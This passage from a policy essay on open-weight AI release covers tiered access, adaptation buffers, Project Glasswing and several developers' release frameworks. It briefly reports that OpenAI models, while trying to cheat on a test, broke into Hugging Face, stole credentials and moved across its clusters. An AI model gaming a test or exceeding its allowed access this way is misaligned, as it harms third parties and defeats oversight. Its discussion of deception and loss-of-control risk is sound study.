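A developer with inconclusive evidence can also give only some people access. Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors argued in 2023 that developers might have to withhold some highly capable models and pursue the benefits of openness in other ways. *Beyond the Binary*, by three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a system of access tiers. Developers would withhold a model by default and open it only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. The paper warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

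The researchers think open weights may remain appropriate for most models, provided the developer first assesses the model with the best current methods and finds it low-risk under a credible standard. They do not ask developers to withdraw models that are already public.

Under the proposal, a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials. The proposal compares this to the UK Biobank and dbGaP, an American genetic database, which release sensitive data to approved users under security rules. A wider group could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. If no arrangement is safe enough, nobody outside would get the model. The proposal acknowledges that this may eventually leave most of the world without access to some of the most capable systems.

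A developer could present the evidence as a safety case, an approach the UK's AI Security Institute has helped to develop. The developer makes specific claims about a model's safety, gives evidence for each, and explains why the evidence supports the claims. Government safety institutes would set the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

Those specialists may disagree. *Beyond the Binary* compares two reports on biological misuse, from the US National Academies and the research organisation RAND. Both found that AI could not yet create a biological threat on its own and that people would still need considerable expertise. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological materials, while RAND looked mainly at general language models, which it thought were rapidly approaching expert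 performance. The first report could support continued monitoring, and the second could support earlier prevention. A model's tier may therefore depend on which threat the assessors study.

An inconclusive result does less harm under tiered access, because scientists keep some access and can produce better evidence. Thinking Machines similarly proposes that a developer should choose the most open option the evidence supports at each step. Every widening of access then requires supporting evidence, and the developer may never reach open weights.

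However, *Beyond the Binary* sets no numerical thresholds between tiers, so two developers could both follow it and treat the same model differently. Petropoulos and colleagues want common standards for this reason. They point out that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests in 2025, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of it without presenting comparable evaluations. When testing is voluntary, a developer that skips it avoids the expense and delay, and its model may still be presumed safe.

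### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration considered acting against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

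The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and more than 200 other organisations eventually signed it. They conceded that open weights carry distinct risks, but opposed prohibition and "premature restrictions" and wanted "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms".

The best argument that supporters of open models make about the burden of proof is that closed models are not safe by default either. People can break into or misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. Anyone who wants special restrictions on open models should therefore have to show that openness causes the harm. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* applies this reasoning to weapons of mass destruction. It argues that an attacker needs practical skill, a laboratory,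 materials and equipment as well as text, and could get much of the same text from a closed model or a foreign open one. The 2026 laboratory trial gives this argument some support, though it was too small to rule out a large benefit from AI.

Supporters of open models also distrust the people who ask for caution. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says many of the safety concerns are sincere, but OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. This financial interest is a good reason for independent review of a closed developer's evidence, but it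 doesn't show that the evidence is wrong. Some signatories have the opposite interest, since companies such as Amazon and Microsoft can sell access to open models they did not have to train.

Anthropic did not sign. Amodei wrote in a post for the company that it had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He thought that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be operating as legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for mandatory pre-release tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Alignment risks come from a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. He spoke favourably of industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

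Amodei wants testing to establish whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it. His best argument for testing is that it does not assume the answer in advance. Waiting for harm to occur could be disastrous in biology, where he fears an attack could take far less time to prepare than a defence. He also thinks testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

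Tech Policy Press similarly argued that any reason for the government to review closed models' safety controls applies to open models too. The usual objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them, though testers can remove them too, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the US government's voluntary review framework apparently leaves out open-weight models.

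#### What counts as a demonstrated harm?

The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. The letter's signatories favour rigorous evaluation, and Amodei agrees with them that open weights widen access, strengthen at least some competition and give customers more control. They may disagree mainly about what "demonstrated" means. The letter is compatible with Amodei's proposal if the word includes dangers that testers have shown before release. If it covers only harm that people have already suffered, the protections come too late to apply to the model that caused it.

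Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing also doesn't settle what should happen when the results are inconclusive. Lawyers distinguish between the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade, and mandatory testing gives developers only the first. A regulator could require every test Amodei wants and still let developers publish the weights by default.

The example of 100 models suggests that the default should depend on how much harm a model could do. Most small models could do only limited damage, so publishing them is reasonable unless there is evidence that they are dangerous. For a model whose misuse could start a pandemic, even a modest chance of danger can outweigh the benefits of many safe releases, so the developer should have to show that the chance is low. Models could first be sorted by training compute and general benchmark scores, though some would be misclassified.

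Waiting for better evidence may not take long. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that the best closed models will stay about six months ahead of the best open model. That lead could give some warning, although filters on a hosted service may prevent the misuse that would have provided it.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, writes that if policymakers set rules before anyone understands the risks, the rules may be badly designed and obstruct progress, but waiting could mean tolerating a great deal of danger. He suggests that companies adopt rough commitments early and improve them as they learn. This works better for a release policy than for a release, because a company can revise a mistaken policy later but can't recall weights it has released.

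### Scheduled releases in return for antitrust protection

If withholding is the default, a developer that profits from keeping its weights can present a commercial decision as caution. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes a remedy. The leading American laboratories want Congress to let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without breaking antitrust law. In exchange, the proposal would require any laboratory that claimed this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

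The protection could be valuable to the laboratories because existing laws only partly protect competitors that agree to slow down AI development until safety research catches up. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court might see such an agreement as an illegal agreement to restrict output.

Gupta and his co-authors care mainly about competition with China. From February 2025 to February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5%. American developers release open models irregularly, so other businesses cannot plan around them. The three also worry about hidden instructions in Chinese models. They acknowledge that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted any, but say that users should not bear the burden of proof when such models enter critical systems.

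Under this arrangement, a laboratory would still have to show that each model was safe enough to publish. But it would also have promised regular releases, so it could no longer withhold everything without explanation. If a model failed, the laboratory could offer a weaker one or remove the dangerous ability and try again.

The schedule could put pressure on the evaluators, since a failed test might leave a laboratory in breach of its promise and at risk of losing its antitrust protection. A missed date should therefore carry no penalty when an independent evaluator has found a danger. Gupta and his co-authors also want releases to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and harmless to the laboratories' intellectual property, and they admit that few models may meet all three conditions. If Chinese open models became more capable than any model an evaluator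 would approve for publication, no American model could meet all three.

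## Should release wait until society can defend itself?

A model that is too dangerous to publish today may become safe to publish later, even if its weights don't change. By then software companies may have fixed the flaws it can find, suppliers of synthetic DNA may be checking orders for dangerous sequences, or vaccine makers may be working faster. A developer could withhold the weights until society's defences are ready. Thinking Machines already considers this readiness as well as the model.

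*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses "adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from an AI ability without changing who has it. The paper sorts these measures by when they take effect. One of its examples is a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving access to the company's files.

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and governments can threaten punishment.
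- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer can't trust what the thief sells.

In the formula for expected harm, N × u × (1 − s) × L, avoidance reduces the number of attempts (N), defence reduces how much the model adds to their chance of success (u), and remedy reduces the harm from each success (L). If society halved all three, expected harm would fall to an eighth, and a model with eight times the uplift previously permitted would come within the limit. None of the three depends on s, the share of attempts that safeguards stop, and publishing the weights removes most of that protection. Bernardi and colleagues therefore see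 adaptation as a way to keep the benefits of open models while reducing the harm. But adaptation can be slow, and they point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the danger.

### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Withholding weights can't keep an ability scarce forever, because the cost of reproducing it falls. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

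Given the falling cost, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". During this limited period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Suppose open models match closed ones after about four months. According to a UK AI Security Institute study cited by The Decoder, the gap in cybersecurity is a few months. If a defence takes two years to build and work starts when the ability first appears in a closed model, this four-month buffer is 20 months too short. Toner suggests lengthening it by forecasting the ability before it appears and by modestly delaying its spread. The next table uses invented figures, in months, to show what each approach might achieve.

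| Time to build the defence | Warning before the ability appears | Lag of open models | Extra delay from withholding | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 24 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 24 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | None |

The extra delay helps only if nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. A forecast can help even if a rival does publish, but only if someone acts on it. At Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year from open models that help amateurs make weapons, 20 months without a defence would mean about 167,000 expected deaths.

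Toner thought the buffer had already begun in 2025 for models that help novices create known pathogens, because AI companies' own tests gave a clear forecast. A defence that takes two years to build would be ready in 2027 if work started then. She acknowledged that buffers may be too short, and that a new technique could suddenly and greatly improve the hacking abilities of models people have already downloaded.

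### Cyberattack: repairs lag behind discoveries

Society can probably prepare most easily for cyberattacks. Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find software flaws, and installing a fix removes the flaw before anyone can exploit it. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding such flaws.

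The model found software flaws much faster than people could fix them. Techzine reported 23,019 findings, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity. Independent security firms checked 1,752 and confirmed 90.6%. By then, Anthropic had disclosed 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

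Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.8% of all findings. Fewer than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer. At 202 fixes every five months, 6,202 fixes would take nearly 13 years. The pace may well improve, but fixes would have to come dozens of times faster to fit within a buffer of a few months.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that Anthropic won't release enough detail for outsiders to check its data. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If so, attackers may already be able to find many of the same flaws with other models, which would give defenders less time than Anthropic supposes.

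A patch also protects only those who install it. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 the year before. The median organisation had 16 such flaws to patch, up from 11. Attackers are getting faster. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its appearance on the US government's list of known exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5. The 43-day and 5-day medians come from different data, so the gap between them doesn't measure exposure exactly, but many organisations clearly remain open to attack for weeks. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) attributes 31% of breaches to exploited flaws, using data from 2025, before the latest models were released.

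Writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes 43 days, for a total of 57 days, so a four-month buffer is long enough to fix a typical flaw but far too short to fix thousands at once. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says the backlog has forced some flaw-reporting programmes to close, including the one for cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool.

### Do open models strengthen the defenders?

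Withholding the weights may itself delay readiness if defenders need capable models to prepare. The signatories of Microsoft's open letter make this argument, and add that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Nvidia says that defenders respond more slowly if they cannot inspect advanced AI, adapt it, and run it on their own infrastructure.

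Their best example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI system got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. The responders wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that this required submitting real attack commands, which the safeguards on hosted models blocked because they could not distinguish responders from attackers. Fortune (2026) identified those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

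The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally take, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

The case shows that open weights can help defenders with work that a hosted model may refuse, without requiring them to send sensitive data to another company. But GLM-5.2 was already public and was used to interpret records of an attack, so the case doesn't show that publishing a much better hacking model would help defenders more than attackers. Closed developers could approve responders in advance to address the refusals, but responders would still have to send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument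 against safeguards on hosted models.

Withholding weights would not have prevented this attack either. OpenAI disclosed that its own models, including an unreleased one, had carried it out while trying to cheat on a test.

In his post for Anthropic, Amodei rejects the assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Whether it does depends partly on who could use the model if its weights were withheld. If only a few companies could, publishing the weights helps a great many defenders. If vetted defenders can already use the model through a hosted service, publishing the weights helps defenders outside that programme, but also every attacker.

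### Biological weapons: defence takes longer

Amodei particularly fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines.

American regulators authorised a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But companies then had to manufacture billions of doses, and health services had to deliver them. A better AI model might shorten the design stage without speeding up manufacturing or delivery much, whereas a software company can copy a finished patch at almost no cost. The company can also fix a flaw before anyone attacks, while a vaccine maker usually has to know which virus it is fighting.

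Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, says a virus can spread far beyond its original target. It also says cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have made materials less of an obstacle. Amodei's claim about the speed of an attack is still a forecast, and the 2026 laboratory trial neither confirmed it nor ruled it out.

Some biological defences don't require anyone to know the virus in advance. Toner, who stresses that she is not a biosecurity expert, offers as illustrations checks on DNA orders, disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and antivirals that work against many viruses. A government could probably buy protective equipment much sooner than it could develop a new antiviral, so a single figure of two years doesn't reflect how widely the time needed varies.

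### Manipulation and loss of control

Readiness is harder to define for large-scale manipulation. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media companies could require proof that an account belongs to a human, that records of where a picture came from could help people recognise genuine material, and that governments could rerun an election in extreme cases. But some defences can lead people to believe that they can't tell fakes from genuine recordings, which lets politicians dismiss real evidence as fake. It is hard to say how sceptical the public would have to be before a release became safe.

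Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation would help against loss of control. People have often adapted to the misuse of dangerous tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. A readiness condition based on patches and vaccines would therefore be of little use to a developer in judging this danger.

### What would measured readiness look like?

A readiness condition needs figures that someone can check. The next table gives three that are already available.

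| Measure | Recent figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Patch time | A median of 43 days for flaws attackers already use | Systems that nobody patches |
| Backlog of flaws | 0.8% of Glasswing findings fixed after five months | Flaws that the next model will find |
| Vaccine time | 11 months from published sequence to American authorisation for COVID-19 | Manufacture and delivery, and viruses that are harder to vaccinate against |

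Screening coverage, the share of DNA orders that suppliers check, would have to be nearly complete to stop a determined buyer. If suppliers with 95% of the market check every order, an attacker can still try the remaining suppliers. A high coverage figure could therefore lead people to overestimate how well they are protected.

Early detection is valuable because harm can grow quickly before anyone responds. If the number of infections doubles every five days, finding an outbreak 20 days sooner means finding it at a sixteenth of the size. Early detection also matters in cybersecurity, because an intruder with more time can reach more machines. After a weekend intrusion, Hugging Face improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

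A developer could turn such figures into a condition for release by stating in advance what level it requires. For example, it might release a model that is good at hacking once maintainers have fixed 95% of the serious flaws the model found and organisations in an agreed sample install urgent patches within two weeks. A more direct test would have a vetted team use the model, with its refusals removed, to attack volunteers' networks. If the attacks mostly failed, the defences would be ready for that model, at least on those networks. Volunteers probably have better security than most, so the developer should include some poorly defended organisations in the test.

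### Who gets access first?

Defenders can't prepare for a model they have never used, but wider access also lets more people misuse it. Staged release is meant to give defenders a head start. Under Thinking Machines' proposal, defenders first get hosted access so they can find weaknesses and patch their systems. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model to build better tools, as the winning team did in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA.

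Anthropic carried out the early part of this plan through Project Glasswing, giving Mythos Preview to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. The project can protect many more people than it includes, because everyone who uses a partner's software can install the resulting patches. But a small hospital with old equipment, or a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings, may have more urgent repairs to make without getting the model or any staff to help. Techzine reports that Anthropic later let partners share their findings more widely, including with regulators.

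For biology, the defenders would include DNA suppliers, vaccine makers and public health agencies. With early access, they could learn what to prepare for, but they would still need money, factories and sometimes new laws. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to invest in resilience to biological and cyber attacks.

### Could the condition ever be met?

Some systems will never be patched, so requiring complete readiness would mean a permanent ban on release. Even a lower standard may be impossible to meet if each new model finds flaws faster than people can fix the earlier ones. A developer can avoid part of this problem by judging readiness against the model it wants to release rather than the newest one.

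Incentives are another obstacle, because the people who have to do most of the defensive work often would not profit from the release. Thinking Machines admits it has not settled how to measure readiness, and nobody has clear authority to declare society ready.

The software industry handles a similar problem by setting a deadline. According to Anthropic's first report on Glasswing, researchers conventionally publish a new flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that is sooner. This keeps a slow company from postponing disclosure forever. For model weights, a deadline could require an independent review of whether the defences are improving and what would speed them up, but it would be reckless to publish a model that could help start a pandemic just because a date had passed.

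If the review finds that the defence is still years away, the developer may do better to remove the dangerous ability from the version it publishes than to keep waiting.

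## Where have developers set the limit?

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 sets out how the company will decide which of its models people can download. In it, DeepSeek restates its commitment to open weights and says that it does not regard openness itself as a risk. Exame reports that the company thinks the question is usually through which channel and under what conditions to release a model, and rarely whether to release it at all.

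DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy, or it may only be revising it. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, but gave no reason for the removal. Guancha described the policy's contents from a copy that social media users had saved.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek rates a new model by comparing it, in each of its four risk areas, with the strongest open-weight models and with frontier models, including those available only through a hosted service.

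| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Carry out a red-line analysis, apply safeguards, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show through a red-line analysis that the remaining risk is below the red line by a safety margin, and record that margin internally |

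Accounts of the policy differ slightly on which levels require the committee's approval. 程 lists approval only among the conditions for L2. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* report that open weights need approval at L2 and above. The latter is more plausible, because otherwise a more capable model would need less approval.

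Suppose a new model scores 50 in biology, below the best open model's 55, which puts it at L1. In hacking it scores 70, between the best open model's 65 and the frontier's 80, which puts it at L2. If it also scores 82 in manipulation, above the frontier's 80, it is at L3 there. DeepSeek could not publish the weights until it had shown a safety margin for manipulation, even if the model was unremarkable in every other respect.

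Most of DeepSeek's best models will probably be at L2. If its last flagship was the strongest open model in some risk area, any successor that improves on it in that area will be at L2 or above. L1 will mostly cover smaller models and models that lag behind another open developer's.

DeepSeek can test closed models only through their hosted services. If a closed model refuses many of the test questions, its score will understate its ability, and DeepSeek's model may seem to have reached the frontier when it hasn't. DeepSeek could instead use the scores that the closed models' developers publish, but those developers may have given their models better tools or more attempts.

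### What DeepSeek tests

DeepSeek defines some of its risk areas more broadly than their names suggest. Chemical and biological risk covers every stage from designing a weapon to using it. Harmful manipulation includes deceiving a few people who make important decisions, as well as influencing large populations. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

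In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a particular channel would reduce the risk enough. 刘 uses deception to illustrate the second question. A model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so poses a different risk from one that is also inclined to deceive. This distinction is useful for assessing loss of control but less reassuring about misuse, because someone who downloads a model can train it to be more willing.

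The third question is the reason for assessing open weights and hosted access separately. DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish in all four risk areas, with the filters that protect its hosted service switched off. That is a sensible minimum, but switching off the filters does not remove the model's refusal training. Press accounts of the policy mention no worst-case fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI carried out on gpt-oss. If DeepSeek leaves the refusals in place, its tests will show what an ordinary user could get from the model, but not what a determined attacker could.

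DeepSeek also promises to reassess models during training, at deployment and after major updates. For open weights, its other measures include monitoring public reports after release and a licence that forbids the four kinds of harm.

### The red-line analysis

At L2 and L3, DeepSeek must also judge the model against red lines that do not depend on how it compares with its rivals. Guancha reports that the red lines follow version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with five red lines across the four risk areas. The framework describes each danger by the environment where people use the model, the source of the threat, and the abilities that make the harm possible. For a cyberattack, these might be a hospital with outdated software, a criminal gang, and the ability to find and exploit flaws without expert help.

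Once DeepSeek releases a model's weights, it controls neither the environment nor the source of the threat, so any safety margin has to come mainly from the model's limited ability or from other people's defences.

L3 is therefore not an outright ban. A model can match the frontier in manipulation and still be well short of the red line if no existing model is very good at manipulating people. But if the frontier crosses a red line, DeepSeek will find it very hard to show a margin for an equally capable open model.

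DeepSeek records the severity and likelihood of each harm, the uncertainty and its sources, and the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. It will not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), the company may then pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. The last two options could let it release a model fairly soon.

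The policy's main weakness is the size of the safety margin, and 程 asks how DeepSeek will quantify it. Suppose a red line is the point at which a model would let 10% of novices complete a harmful task. DeepSeek could record a margin for a model that would let 2% succeed and for one that would let 9% succeed, but the 9% model's margin is too small to cover ordinary testing errors, let alone later improvements to the model.

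Outsiders may also find it hard to check the decision. With each release, DeepSeek will publish a model card, a document that describes the model, summarises the test results, including any from outside evaluators, and gives the reasons for the decision. But the policy only requires DeepSeek to document the safety margin internally, and Guancha asks how much of the assessment the public will see.

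DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. The committee supervises the policy, considers major revisions to it, and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. Having lawyers and security staff on the committee should help, but all the regular members work for a company that may want to publish the model.

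DeepSeek commissioned an outside evaluator, Concordia AI, to assess its DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November 2026. Most open models get less scrutiny than this. But Concordia also helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines, so someone else would have to check whether those lines are in the right place.

### Limits based on harm

In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta started by describing catastrophes it wanted to prevent, in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, rather than by ranking models against each other. It then worked out scenarios that could lead to those catastrophes. The outcomes included an automated break-in to the network of a company that followed good security practice, and the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill.

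Meta considered a model high-risk if it would significantly help someone towards one of these scenarios, but not enough to carry it out. Meta would not release such a model, and would limit access to a core research team until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. It considered the risk critical if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario and Meta could not prevent this in the planned form of release. Meta would then stop development and limit access to a small number of experts.

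The word "uniquely" makes the critical level depend partly on what attackers can already do without Meta's model. If they could do the same thing with another company's model, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it. Meta gave no numerical thresholds because it thought the science of evaluation was not yet reliable enough to support them. It left the judgement to its senior decision-makers.

OpenAI described a similar rule to NTIA in 2024. It rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas, including cybersecurity, weapons and persuasion. It would deploy a model rated High or Critical only if safeguards reduced the risk to Medium, and it would not train a Critical model without them. OpenAI has since revised this framework.

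OpenAI said that developers should assess open-weight models differently, though it did not propose a separate threshold for them. It said that tests should cover a reasonable range of ways someone could alter the model, and that the developer might be unable to rely on safeguards outside the weights. In practice, this makes the limit stricter for open weights, because filters and monitoring could make a model rated High acceptable on an API but not for download. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 after concluding that it remained below High even when fine-tuned to do harm.

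OpenAI also suggested reserving such assessments for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, because testing would add little to their cost. It thought cheaper models were much less likely to be dangerous, and that testing could use up a substantial share of a small developer's budget. Cost has turned out to be a poor guide. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model, published at the end of 2024, used about $5.6 million of computing. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but a cutoff in the hundreds of millions would probably have exempted one of the strongest open models of its time.

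### A release decision without a stated limit

When Thinking Machines published its Inkling models in July 2026, it had not named a capability level at which it would withhold them. Instead, it considers whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. To judge safety, it looks at which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible the model is, and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. Readiness depends on whether organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have built AI tools that strengthen defences on a large scale.

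Neither Inkling model was at the frontier, so the company looked mainly at whether publishing them would add material risk to what existing open models already posed. Its own tests had three parts:

- The first measured what the models knew about weapons and hacking, and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings.
- The second covered a wide range of other misuse, including harmful requests when the models could use software tools.
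- The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound.

Thinking Machines reports that both models performed similarly to other open models in all three. Among the outside testers, Scale AI looked for cases where the models broke Thinking Machines' rules, and Handshake AI examined how the models treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide.

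The company considered it important, but not sufficient, that the models did not advance the frontier of dangerous abilities. A model with no new abilities can still make existing ones easier to use, so the company also considered whether Inkling would make it easier to do harm because it handles images and sound and is simple to customise. It concluded that Inkling would not do so to any meaningful extent, since equally strong or stronger models were already available for download.

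Thinking Machines answered the second question on much the same basis, noting that defenders were already dealing with models at or above Inkling's level. That is a reasonable argument for publishing Inkling, but it does not show that the defences were adequate. It also leaves open what the company would do with a model more capable than any people can already download, which is when the second question would matter most.

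Thinking Machines says its approach will have to change as its models near the frontier. It has promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions, but it has not yet said what increase in ability or accessibility would make it withhold the weights.

### Removing the ability instead

Some Chinese developers have responded to the danger by changing their models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are less able to attack computer systems and more able to defend them.

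Tencent released its open model Hy4 on 4 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, the company limited the cybersecurity material in its training data to defensive content. It filtered out exploit development (writing code to take advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The filter may also make Hy4 less useful to defenders. Moonshot similarly reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) dates to October.

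Alibaba went further and introduced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson do not say whether the reason was safety or commercial. Alibaba has not stopped publishing weights altogether. TechNode reported on 4 December that it had opened a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B. To help defenders prepare, Z.AI warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3 in August.

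None of these reports mentions a written limit at Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has said that models will reach a threshold in cybersecurity, and soon in biology, at which they can actually do harm. He did not say where that threshold is or what Tencent would do when a model reached it.

The companies may also have been responding to the government. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Such a ban would give a developer that wants foreign users a reason to reduce its models' hacking ability, whether or not it had a limit of its own.

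Without published tests, it is hard to tell how much these changes achieved. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, according to Actualno. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no existing method eliminates the risk.

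### How the limits compare

The table sets the written rules beside the reported practice of the three Chinese companies.

| Developer | Risk areas | Fixed or relative limit | Test conditions for open weights | Who approves | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (2026) | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Relative levels, followed by fixed red lines | Hosted filters switched off | Internal ethics committee, from L2 | At L3, no weights without a documented safety margin |
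| Meta (2025) | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons | Mostly fixed | Tools that an attacker might add | Senior decision-makers | No release at high risk; development stops at critical risk |
| OpenAI (2024) | Cyberattack, weapons, persuasion, autonomy | Fixed | Changes an attacker might make, including fine-tuning | Company leadership | No deployment unless safeguards reduce the risk to Medium |
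| Thinking Machines (2026) | Weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, general misuse, harm to vulnerable users | Relative to existing open models | Refusals removed by fine-tuning | Not stated | No limit stated |
| Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot (2026) | Mainly cyberattack | None reported | None reported | None reported | No rule reported; all three reduced hacking ability, and Alibaba also withheld its flagship's weights |

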